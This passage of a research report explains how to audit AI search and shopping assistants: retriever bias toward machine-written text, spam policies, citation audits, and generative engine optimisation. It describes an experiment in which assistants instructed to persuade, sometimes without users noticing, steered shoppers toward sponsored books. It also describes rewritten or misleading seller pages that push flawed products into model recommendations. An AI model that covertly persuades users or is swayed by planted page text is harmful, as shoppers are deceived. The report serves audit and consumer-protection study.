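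*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on passages labelled as relevant favoured machine-written text on all 14 datasets. General-purpose embedding models, which a company might well buy for its own search, varied widely. GTE favoured machine-written text on 13 datasets, while BCE favoured human-written text on 12.

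Their explanation starts with the training labels. In MS MARCO, the passages marked as relevant are easier for a language model to predict than the rest and use slightly rarer words. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to pick out relevant passages can therefore also learn to favor these two features, which machine-written text shares.

To test this, Huang and colleagues changed the irrelevant examples used in training. In one version, every irrelevant example was a passage that people had marked as relevant to some other question, so the relevant and irrelevant examples had a similar style. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average preference for machine-written text was −0.023, compared with −0.097 under standard training. The retriever also became worse at finding relevant passages.

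Their other fix needs no retraining. They averaged the difference between the embeddings of machine-written passages and those of their human-written counterparts, which gave a direction n of length 1. They then removed that component from every passage's embedding v:

v′ = v − (v · n)n

Across five datasets, this left one retriever with 10% of its original bias and the other four with between 48% and 67%.

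Predictability alone explains little of how retrievers score passages. Xion and Nejdl checked how often a retriever gave the higher score to the passage in a pair that was more predictable to it. This happened only about half the time, and in one case just 42% of the time. Huang and colleagues found correlations between predictability and retrieval score of at most 0.033 in either direction. They accept that other features of the training data may also contribute.

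An auditor can't assume that an untested retriever is neutral or that it favours machine-written text. Training on MS MARCO or similar labels makes this bias more likely, but a test on the retriever's own material is far better evidence. Most of the published tests used text from Llama 2, a 2023 model, and current models may write differently enough to change the result.

The auditor could take 400 pages written before 2022, have two or three current models rewrite each one at the same length without changing the facts, and add the originals and rewrites to a test index. For each model, the auditor would record how often the rewrite ranks above the original on real shoppers' questions. With 400 pairs, the margin of error is about five points either side of 50%, so a result of 60% would be clear evidence of bias. The auditor would need to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the embedding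 model.

Microsoft says that Bing's ranking models learn partly from examples labelled by people, AI systems or both. That resembles the training Huang and colleagues studied, but Bing also ranks pages by their links and by how users behave, so we can't tell from the laboratory results whether it favours machine-written or human-written pages.

### Google's spam policy

In March 2024, Google replaced its rule on automatically generated text with a policy on scaled content abuse, which applies whether people or machines do the writing. Google now forbids generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help users. Its examples include using generative AI to produce pages that add no value, stitching together material from other pages, and spreading pages over several sites to hide how many there are. Publishing all forty purifier articles would probably break the rule,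 but publishing just one probably wouldn't.

On 15 May 2026 Google expanded its definition of spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". The earlier wording mentioned only deceiving users and manipulating rankings (Schwartz, *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*). Google's *Latest documentation updates* calls the change a clarification, and PPC Land (2026) reports that it applied existing rules without adding new ones. Hidden text, for example, now clearly counts as spam when its purpose is to influence an AI summary. Google's policy has no separate list of tactics for manipulating AI answers, so it doesn't settle whether a seller may rank its own product first in its own buying guide.

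*Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) describes two ways Google enforces the policy. An automated system called SpamBrain demotes pages without telling their owners, and Google warns that recovery may take months. Human reviewers can also impose a manual action, which comes with a written notice and a right to ask for reconsideration. A site under manual action can also lose its advertising, because Google bars its ads from pages that break the spam policy and, since December 2024, has barred ads that link to sites removed by manual action. Google has never published the number of pages or rate of publishing that triggers the policy.

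Outsiders can learn little from a site's traffic about how a search engine has treated it. In 2023 the marketer Jake Ward described using AI to publish about 1,800 articles for a startup called Causal, on topics copied from a competitor's site. He claimed 3.6 million visits. Rijo cites figures showing that Causal had about 610,000 visits in early October and 190,000 by mid-December. The timing suggests that Google acted, but outsiders can't tell from the figures what it did or which pages it penalised.

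Evidence about enforcement in 2026 is also indirect. Google had released four spam updates by October. In *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, Montti (2026) said that the August update appeared to target mass-generated pages. In *Is Google Issuing More Google Search Manual Action Penalties?*, Schwartz (2026) reported that some search consultants had noticed more manual actions. Both accounts rely on what people outside Google could see.

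Lily Ray, a consultant, used 100 searches for business software to test how Google's AI answers treat brands that rank themselves first in their own "best of" lists. The answers left the brand out of the recommendation in 83% of the cases where they cited its list, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*. That is encouraging for shoppers who ask about the Halden 3, but it doesn't show that the spam policy was responsible. Ray also has a commercial interest, because she advises companies that Google has penalised.

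Outsiders can read Google's rules and update announcements, and site owners can check for manual actions against their own sites. But outsiders can't see the full set of pages Google considered for a question, so they can't calculate the pool share. Google also forbids automated searches without its permission, which makes a large independent audit difficult.

An auditor's location can also affect the results. If the Halden 3's seller paid a well-known newspaper to host its article, mainly to benefit from the newspaper's ranking, Google might penalise the page in results shown in the United States. In the European Economic Area, it would lift the penalty and might instead rank that part of the newspaper's site separately. Audits run from Berlin and New York could therefore find the article in different positions.

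### Rules at Bing and OpenAI

Bing used to treat all machine-generated content as malicious. Under its February 2026 guidelines, it may exclude large-scale content generated without oversight, quality control or editorial review, as Search Engine Journal reported. The guidelines also cover text designed to trigger citations in AI answers, and prompt injection, the planting of instructions in a page for a language model to follow. Spam can lead to demotion or removal from the index, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)*. Site owners can appeal a removal, but Microsoft lists no search-removal report for spam, only reports for copyright, privacy and government requests.

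Microsoft says its Bing grounding service, which supplies web results for language models to base their answers on, powers nearly every major AI assistant, PPC Land reported. If that is right, a page that Bing wrongly admits could reach several assistants as well as Bing's own search results.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a comparable spam policy for ChatGPT search. ChatGPT often restricts its searches to particular websites. One contributor to Search Engine Journal thinks this is partly to keep out spam, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed that. An auditor can record which sites ChatGPT cites but has no published rule to check them against.

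## Auditing the sources and products that AI assistants recommend

Outsiders can't inspect the index behind ChatGPT or Gemini, but they can ask the assistants what shoppers ask and record the answers. Researchers did this in 2026 to measure how many cited pages are machine-written and how much product recommendations vary. The method works less well for detecting whether the company running an assistant steers shoppers towards products it earns money from, because the company's instructions to the model are hidden.

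### Running an audit from outside

An auditor first needs questions that real people have asked. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) takes them from two public collections of chatbot conversations. A small language model picked out messages that seemed to ask for buying advice, and people confirmed 2,528 of the 2,839 they checked. The researchers narrowed these to 117 questions about physical products, with a median length of eight words, and submitted them with the original spelling. Both collections overrepresent people interested in technology, so the questions may be more representative of what buyers ask about phones than about air purifiers.

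The auditor then asks each question several times, because language models choose their words partly at random and search results change. If an assistant recommends the Halden 3 in one answer out of five, an auditor who asks three times will miss it about half the time, and one who asks ten times will miss it about 11% of the time. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked each question three times, usually about two hours apart.

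Auditors use the assistant's own website or app to record what shoppers see. For ChatGPT and Gemini, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues opened a fresh, logged-out browser for every question, connected through home internet addresses in the Netherlands, and saved the page, screenshots and network traffic. Using a fresh browser keeps earlier conversations from affecting the answer, but it also hides any effect of a shopper's history. Settings matter too. The team let ChatGPT decide whether to search and collected about three cited pages per answer, while researchers in a separate audit of health, politics and environment questions switched on its web search every time and collected about 15.

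Next, the auditor extracts the products and cited pages from each answer and merges duplicates. "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" should count as one product, and two links that differ only in their tracking codes should count as one page. The auditor also has to decide which list of sources to count, because an answer can have more than one. Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results, cited an average of 5.8 pages in the text but listed 7.2 in a separate panel.

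An audit of this size produces more than a thousand answers, so researchers often have a language model label them, for example by whether they call a product "the best". To check the labels, two or more people label a sample independently, settle their disagreements and compare the model's labels with their own. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did this for most of their labels, but only spot-checked how the model sorted websites into types such as review sites and retailers.

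Finally, the auditor compares the assistants. Asking each of 117 questions three times gives 351 answers, but answers to the same question tend to be similar, so treating all 351 as independent would make the margin of error look too small. The auditor also needs to measure how much each assistant's answers vary when a question is repeated, because two assistants can answer the same question differently by chance alone.

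### Machine-written pages among the citations

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about health, politics and the environment. The assistants cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and Pangram's detector classified 16% of those as AI-generated. Copilot had the highest share at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%.

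The shares for individual assistants are low compared with the overall 16% because the researchers divided by all the pages an assistant cited, including PDFs, videos and dead links that the detector never read. If the researchers could read 73% of the pages ChatGPT cited, which was the average, about 10% of those readable pages were machine-written.

Blocking the 35 sites with the most machine-written citations would remove only a quarter of all such citations. Most sites where the detector flagged any page had exactly one flagged page. The 35 also include Wikipedia, where the detector flagged 15 of 1,180 pages, and the US government's archive of medical papers, where it flagged 44 of 1,078. Others on the list look like better targets, such as iere.org, where it flagged all 62 cited pages, and biologyinsights.com, where it flagged all 41.

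Shoppers would have trouble spotting these pages themselves. Allaham and Diakopoulos read 200 of the flagged pages and found none that disclosed the use of AI. The owners of one site, Factually, however, call it an AI-powered research tool and admit on its homepage that accuracy is hard. Copilot cited Factually more often on politics than any other site with machine-written pages, and in those answers it was using another AI system's output as evidence.

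Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, found much higher shares for ChatGPT alone, classifying 38.9% of its references as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Both work at Graphite, the search marketing firm, and collected the references as starting material for simulations of assistants that read their own output.

Their questions explain much of the difference from the earlier audit. Of about 1,000 questions, 843 asked ChatGPT to compare things such as products, businesses or places. Many of these came from popular search terms, and marketers compete to appear in the answers. The other 159 asked for general advice, such as how to improve personal branding. In January, 41.1% of the references for comparison questions were machine-written, compared with 20.6% for advice questions. The topics that Allaham and Diakopoulos chose lead more often to official and scientific sources.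 Among the 25 sites cited most by the four assistants they tested, government sites received a third of the citations. A search for the best air purifier turns up more buying guides, which a seller can generate cheaply.

The studies also count AI-generated pages differently. Druck and Smith counted pages that the detector GPTZero labelled "AI" or "Mixed". Allaham and Diakopoulos did not count pages that Pangram labelled "Possibly AI", but including them would only have raised their overall share from 16% to about 17%. GPTZero may apply "Mixed" more freely than Pangram applies "Possibly AI", but Druck and Smith don't report how many pages were labelled "Mixed", so the effect of counting them is unknown.

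The choice of detector probably matters less. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran both Pangram and GPTZero on 105 recent articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. After they assigned each mixed case to one category, Pangram flagged 72 articles and GPTZero 73, although the two gave different results for 19 articles. The totals may not be as close for buying guides as they were for these news articles. Still, a fourfold gap for the same assistant is too large to attribute to the detector without better evidence. Even the 20.6% for advice questions is about twice the adjusted figure of 10%, and explaining the remaining gap would require running both detectors on the same cited pages.

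The increase between January and June is easier to interpret because Druck and Smith used the same questions in both months. The machine-written share rose by 4.7 points for comparison questions and 6.9 points for advice questions. The overall share rose by only 3.8 points because advice questions, which have the lower share, accounted for more of the references in June. The increase could come from growth in machine-written pages, a change in how ChatGPT searches, or both.

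Neither study shows that assistants prefer machine-written pages, because neither measured how many of the pages the assistants could have cited were machine-written. If ChatGPT mostly cited recent articles, its 42.7% would be slightly below Graphite's estimate that half of new English articles are machine-written. It would look high compared with the 24% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for the whole web.

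### How much the recommendations vary

To compare lists of products or sources, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of different items across both:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose ChatGPT and Gemini each cite five domains in answer to the same question, and only one domain appears in both lists. The two lists contain nine different domains, so the overlap is 1/9, or about 11%. If they shared three domains, the overlap would be 3/7, or about 43%. The score ranges from zero for lists with nothing in common to 100% for identical lists.

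By this measure, ChatGPT and Gemini shared an average of 5.4% of the domains they displayed for the same question, and in 76.7% of the comparisons they shared none. ChatGPT's most common sources were the technology review sites TechRadar and Tom's Guide, while Gemini's were PCMag, Reddit and YouTube. Review sites and other publications made up 57% of the domains that ChatGPT displayed but only 25% in AI Overviews, where retailers and manufacturers together made up 34%. If those proportions held for air purifiers, the seller's article about the Halden 3 would be more likely to appear in ChatGPT, and its product listing in AI Overviews.

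The assistants also worded their recommendations differently. ChatGPT stated a first-person preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of its answers that named at least one product or brand, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. ChatGPT also called something "the best" in 73% of these answers, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews.

But ChatGPT was the least consistent of the three about what to buy. When the researchers repeated a question, its lists of recommended products overlapped by 18% on average, compared with 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question differed about as much as a ChatGPT answer and an AI Overview did. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the researchers didn't merge different names for the same product. Even so, a shopper who repeats a question could get a different recommendation, stated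 just as confidently.

A screenshot of one recommendation is therefore poor evidence of what an assistant usually recommends. An auditor should report how many answers named the Halden 3 out of how many attempts, and how often it came first. The auditor should also repeat each question when recording sources. ChatGPT produced an average of 2.65 domains per question after one request and a total of 5.56 after three, and the total would probably have kept rising with more requests.

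The researchers recovered an AI Overview in only 134 of 351 searches, so their consistency figures for AI Overviews cover just the questions for which Google showed a summary. Those questions may have been easier to answer consistently.

### Why an API audit can mislead

Many auditors use an API, the connection through which developers build a provider's models into their own software. Audits through an API are easier to automate, and the auditor can choose the model and keep its settings fixed. Auditing the assistant's own interface tests the product that shoppers use, but the provider can change it without notice.

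Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues tested whether the interface and API give similar results by sending each question to the API as soon as they had captured the interface's answer, typically within a fifth of a second. ChatGPT's interface and API shared 12.0% of their displayed domains on average, and in 60.9% of pairs they shared none. For Gemini, the average overlap was 14.8%.

Random variation doesn't explain the gap between interface and API, because each interface's answer shared more of its domains with its own answer from hours earlier than with the API's answer from the same moment. When the researchers repeated a question hours later, ChatGPT's two interface answers had 26.0% of their domains in common, and its two API answers had 37.9%. For Gemini, the overlaps were 29.8% and 43.0%.

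The kinds of sources also differed. Manufacturers' sites appeared more often through OpenAI's API, while technology publications appeared more often in ChatGPT. YouTube was 44 percentage points more likely to appear through Gemini's API than in its interface, and Reddit was 29 points more likely. An auditor who checked the Halden 3 through OpenAI's API could therefore conclude that ChatGPT relies on the maker's website when most shoppers are seeing links to reviews.

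The researchers don't know what causes these differences. ChatGPT's website doesn't show logged-out users which model it is using, so the API requests may have gone to a different one. A model mismatch is less likely to be the whole explanation for Gemini, because its website showed the default model and the researchers chose the same one for the API. The gap was still almost as wide. The website and the API may also differ in their search tools, hidden instructions or other software around the model.

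OpenAI's API lists both the pages its search returned and the pages the answer cited, which averaged 37 and 3 per question, respectively. An auditor could run a detector on the pages in both lists to compare the exposure share with the citation share. Gemini's API lists only the sources linked to the answer, so it doesn't allow this comparison.

An API suits experiments in which the auditor changes one thing, such as the wording of a product page, and keeps everything else the same. The auditor needs to use the interface to support claims about what shoppers saw, particularly in a consumer-protection case, where a regulator has to show what a company presented to the public. If an audit has to rely mostly on an API, the auditor should first put a sample of questions to both the API and the interface, and publish how much the answers overlap alongside the results.

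### When the assistant's operator is paid to promote products

OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite research showing that ads are most likely to appear with requests for product recommendations. An ad next to an answer doesn't change the answer, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it didn't accept sponsorship in its product rankings. The audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues didn't test whether advertisers do better in the recommendations. Licensing deals can also influence which sources an assistant uses. For example, OpenAI and Google both have agreements for live access to Reddit.

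In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what could happen if an operator told its assistant to favour sponsors. They recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books, and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The software randomly chose a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a shopping assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

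The researchers varied how the software promoted the sponsored books. Afterwards they asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the software had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
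| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

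One book in five was sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting the sponsored books first made little difference on the search page or in the chat. Instructing the model to persuade had a large effect, which was similar for all five models.

Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive assistant reported any bias, although those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured. Persuasion didn't seem to leave people less happy with their choice. Participants could swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no significant differences between groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each group that had talked to a persuasive assistant.

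The assistants praised the sponsored books and talked down the alternatives. They were 55 percentage points more likely to attach caveats or warnings to an unsponsored book than to a sponsored one, and they wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book. Outright false claims were rare. Conversations with more caveats about the alternatives were also more likely to end in a sponsored choice. The models determined when these tactics appeared, so this correlation doesn't prove that the caveats caused the choices.

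Labels may work better than the headline result suggests. Participants who saw the label and warning were 5.7 percentage points less likely to choose a sponsored book, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But with about 400 people in each group, the margin of error is nearly seven points either way, so the true reduction could be zero or as large as 12 points. The researchers also tested the labelled version in February, with participants recruited separately from January's unlabelled group. Even with labels, more than half of the participants chose a sponsored book.

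The experiment shows what current models can do when an operator instructs them to sell, but it provides no evidence that OpenAI or Google gives such instructions. The stakes were low, since participants were choosing a free book, normally priced at $7.40 on average. Someone spending $150 on an air purifier might check other sources before buying. But the software picked the sponsored books at random, and an advertiser who could match products to shoppers might persuade more of them.

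An auditor could test deployed assistants for these tactics by collecting answers that mention both advertised and unadvertised purifiers, then comparing how many words and caveats each product gets. A difference wouldn't prove steering, because companies often advertise products that reviewers already like. Collecting answers before, during and after an advertising campaign would give stronger evidence, especially if the product's price and reviews stayed the same. Only someone with access to the operator's systems could check the assistant's instructions directly.

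### What European law will require of ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, will give some outsiders part of that access. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Act. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has four months from notification, or until January 2027, to meet the additional duties. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) gives the deadline as the end of December.

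| Duty | What it could add to an outside audit | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | OpenAI's own account of the risks from its search, ranking and advertising systems | First assessment by January 2027, then at least yearly |
| Undergo an independent audit | An outside firm's opinion on whether OpenAI meets its duties | At least yearly, so the first should be complete around January 2028 |
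| Publish a searchable archive of ads | A list of advertised products to compare with the recommendations | From January 2027 |
| Give researchers access to publicly accessible data | Easier collection of what the interface shows | From January 2027 |
| Give vetted researchers access to internal data | Possibly search logs or ranking data that outsiders can't collect | Requests possible from January 2027 |

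The risk assessment may not cover shopping in much detail. The Commission's announcement lists illegal content, harm to minors, well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. Consumer protection falls under fundamental rights in the Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the assessment should also cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, and that OpenAI will have to account for its advertising system.

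OpenAI must send its risk assessment to the regulators when it is finished, but the Act lets a company delay publication until three months after it receives the audit report. The public may therefore not see the first assessment until spring 2028, and OpenAI can remove confidential information from it. OpenAI will also choose and pay the auditor, although the Act sets rules on the auditor's independence.

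Researchers could produce evidence sooner by getting access to OpenAI's internal data. They need approval from a national regulator, and for ChatGPT this will involve Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Their project must help to detect or understand systemic risks in the EU, or assess how well OpenAI is reducing them. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Researchers could similarly ask OpenAI which pages ChatGPT retrieved for shopping questions and how often it cited each one. With that data, they could measure the exposure share for the consumer product itself.

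The right to publicly accessible data is open to more people, including researchers at nonprofits, and doesn't require the same vetting. But it is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a site like Reddit, where posts already exist for anyone to collect, because ChatGPT generates an answer only when someone asks a question. Regulators may have to decide whether the right covers sending thousands of automated questions, the method used in the interface audits.

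It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. The European Commission calls ChatGPT a hybrid service because it can answer with or without searching the web. The Commission says it will be able to investigate related systems where applicable. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a related system, but regulators haven't decided. In the product audit, 21% of ChatGPT's answers displayed no sources. If some of those were written without a web search, OpenAI could argue that the designation doesn't cover them, even when they recommend a specific product.

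## Testing whether sellers' rewritten text changes the recommendation

Sellers can try to influence an assistant's recommendations through generative engine optimisation (GEO), although they can't edit its instructions. Tests have found large effects when researchers gave rewritten pages directly to a model. There is much less evidence that rewriting a page helps an assistant find it.

### Isolating the effect of the wording

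A seller who rewrites the Halden 3's listing and then sees the purifier in more of ChatGPT's answers can't be sure that the rewrite caused the increase. ChatGPT may have changed in the meantime, and its recommendations vary widely between requests.

In a controlled test, the auditor prepares several versions of one product's listing, all with the same specifications, rating and price. The auditor shuffles their order because models often rank an option higher just for its position. The assistant ranks the versions, and the auditor records each one's average rank and how often it comes first. If wording made no difference, each of six versions would come first about 17% of the time. Researchers have run similar tests, including one called ACES, on agents that place orders.

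Win rates can't show which of two versions has the stronger effect when both win nearly every time. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the effect in money instead. They matched pairs of products on price, rating and specifications, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. In six of the conditions they tested, the product with the added sentence won at least 95% of trials at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel its advantage ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $2.40 to $32.10 on a $150 purifier.

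Some of the added sentences, such as those giving a sales figure, would be useful to a shopper if true. Others only rephrased a fact. For example, one listing gave the share of buyers who keep the product (nine in ten), while its rival gave the share who return it (one in ten). These are equivalent, but the difference in wording had one of the largest effects.

### What each kind of test leaves out

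GEO is often said to raise visibility by up to 40%. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, traces the figure to the paper that introduced the term. In that paper's experiment, GPT-3.5 answered each question using the top five Google results, one of which had been rewritten. Adding quotations raised the rewritten page's share of the answer, with earlier passages counting more, from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative increase of 41%. The page was already in the model's input, so the experiment didn't test whether a search system would find it or whether anyone would click on it.

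The chance that an assistant cites a page depends on three steps:

chance of citation = chance of a web search × chance of retrieval after a search × chance of citation after retrieval

Suppose an assistant always searches, and a rewrite lowers a page's chance of being retrieved from 30% to 20% but raises its chance of being cited once retrieved from 20% to 26%. The page's overall chance of being cited falls from 6% to 5.2%. A test that skipped retrieval and gave the page directly to the model would show a 30% improvement.

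When researchers rewrote only the body of a page in SAGEO Arena, a simulated search system with 171,003 documents, the page's presence in the first 20 results fell by about 9%, its presence in the top ten after reranking fell by 16%, and its citations fell by 6%.

| Kind of test | What it measures | What it skips |
|---|---|---|
| Text handed to a model | How the model compares and ranks the versions | Crawling, indexing and retrieval |
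| Simulated search system | Retrieval, reranking and citation within a fixed collection | Crawling and the provider's own ranking rules |
| Live pages with their addresses supplied | How a deployed assistant reads and ranks the pages | Finding those pages among the rest of the web |
| Live pages and ordinary questions | The combined effect of every step up to the answer | No step, but the auditor can't see where a page dropped out |

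Even when the test supplies the text, most simple rewriting rules don't transfer well. Martinez reports that in C-SEO Bench, only three of 54 combinations of rewriting method and subject area produced a significant gain. In a separate test of product listings, ten of 15 rules of thumb had no effect or did harm, although prompts refined through repeated testing worked better. Gains also shrank as more competing pages used the same method. The most dependable influences were how directly a page addressed the question and where it appeared in the model's input. Sellers can't directly control that position.

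Martinez found no technique shown to make pages easier to find, or to bring in more visitors, over time and on several assistants. On one website that rewrote some of its pages, total visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the pages it hadn't rewritten also rose 3.5-fold. After adjusting for that growth, the researchers estimated that rewriting had multiplied visits by 1.82, but a placebo test couldn't rule out chance.

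A model can also recognise a product but rarely recommend it. In a study of 112 startups, ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of their products by name but mentioned them in only 3.3% of answers to general questions about what to use.

### LIVE-GEO's test on three assistants

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, tested rewritten pages on deployed assistants with a benchmark called LIVE-GEO. They invented 80 brands in obscure product categories and published six product pages for each. All six products had the same specifications, with prices within 0.2% of the brand's base price. They left one page's template-generated text unchanged. On each of the other five, they rewrote the description and seven customer reviews using a different GEO strategy.

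The researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the addresses of the six pages in shuffled order and asked them to read and rank the products. The version written with CORE, a strategy that repeatedly revises text using feedback from models' rankings, came first for 76.3% of brands on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini. No other version came first for more than 11.3% of brands on any of the three models.

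Depending on the pair, two assistants chose the same top product for only 48.8% to 66.3% of brands. Much of that agreement reflects CORE's overall lead. If each assistant had picked winners independently at its own overall rates, pairs would still have agreed on about 47% to 53% of brands. Gemini and Grok agreed on 49%, barely more than the 47% expected for that pair. A seller who tests a listing on one assistant therefore learns little about how that product will do on another.

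Candidate order also changed the results. On ChatGPT, with equal prices, CORE came first for 93.8% of brands when its page was listed first and 73.8% when it was listed last. On Gemini, CORE won 82.5% of the time in shuffled lists, but only 28.8% when its page was always first and 23.8% when it was always last. These results are hard to reconcile. In a shuffled list, CORE's page should be first or last about a third of the time, so even if it had won every time from the four middle places, its total would have been only about 75%. Something else probably changed between the runs, such as Gemini itself or how it read the pages. Kong and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, so their main result for Gemini is less reliable than it looks.

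The comparison also favoured CORE. Three of the six researchers had helped create it, and they used ChatGPT's rankings of the same products to revise CORE's text before the final test, but didn't do this for the other strategies. CORE's lead on Gemini and Grok suggests that its advantage isn't specific to ChatGPT, but a fairer test would use brands that CORE hadn't been tuned on. The product names also included the names of the strategies. When the researchers replaced these with neutral names on ChatGPT, CORE took 76.3% of first places, compared with 83.8% in the matching run.

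The assistants didn't have to find the pages themselves. When ChatGPT received only the address of a brand's main page and had to open the products from there, CORE came first for 46.3% of brands instead of 76.3%. The share hardly changed on Grok. This test also skipped the search step, so the study can't show whether any of the pages would appear in answers to an ordinary shopper's question.

A strategy that works on several models can backfire on another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked CORE last on average and put the original text first for 44.9% of brands. The model received the text through an API, and Claude's consumer app might behave differently.

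The six products had identical specifications, so a shopper lost nothing when CORE won. LIVE-GEO measures how much wording can change a ranking, but measuring harm to shoppers requires products that differ in quality.

### How often flawed products enter the recommendations

In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran that test with 600 shopping questions, 100 of them about air purifiers. They collected products and web sources with ChatGPT's shopping research tool. For each question, they chose three products that were worse than the best option or failed one of the shopper's firm requirements. They then gave a language model the sources for all the candidates, replacing one seller-controlled source with a misleading version. In a control condition, the replacement used the same format but kept the facts accurate and included the product's main limitation.

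The table shows how often the flawed product entered the model's top three. The misleading results are averages over eight realistic kinds of rewriting.

| Model | Original source | Accurate rewrite | Misleading rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2% | 3.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 5.8% | 8.1% | 78.3% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.4% | 12.7% | 90.9% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger model, did only slightly better. Its rate rose from 4.6% under the accurate rewrite to 72.6% under the misleading ones. Gemma's answers put the flawed product in the top three 58.6% of the time even when they recognised its flaw, compared with 92.8% when they missed it.

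GPT-5.5 both wrote the misleading sources and judged how well each product met the shopper's needs. People audited only 60 cases. The experiment supplied every source directly, so it shows what can happen after an assistant retrieves a misleading page, but not how often shoppers receive recommendations affected by such pages. As some evidence of real cases, *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 incident in China, recorded by the OECD, in which AI systems allegedly recommended fictitious or poor-quality products.

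### Whether models prefer descriptions written by models

A seller may gain an advantage by having a model write the listing, even without using a GEO strategy. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI–AI bias* with 109 products from an online shop. GPT-4 extracted each product's features from its human-written description, and five models each wrote a new description from those features and the product's title. The same models then recommended one of two products, one with the human description and one with a machine-written version, and saw each pair in both orders.

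| Text written by GPT-4 | Models chose it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 89% | 36% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Film plot summaries | 70% | 58% |

With GPT-3.5's product descriptions, the figures were 66% for models and 29% for people. The human comparison helps check whether the models were simply choosing better writing. If they were, people should have liked GPT-4's descriptions too.

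But the human figures are rough, because only 13 research assistants took part, with six judging each kind of item. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people choosing among four ads gave 51.1% of their clicks to model-written ones. Those ads targeted personality traits, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that 36% may understate how much shoppers like machine-written text. The 51.1% is still far below the models' 89%.

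The models didn't seem to favour their own writing in particular. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that a model's preference for its own text added only 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, so a seller could have used one description for all of them. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the analysis uses public data that others can check.

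All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a direct repeat on newer ones. LIVE-GEO isn't a direct repeat because its original descriptions came from templates, not people. Results like these can change between model generations. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reran its 2024 tests on newer models and found that they rated algorithms above human experts more often than the older models had.

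An auditor could repeat the product test on current models, using human-written listings from before 2022. The auditor should recruit at least a few hundred shoppers for the human comparison.

### Comparing claims with specifications

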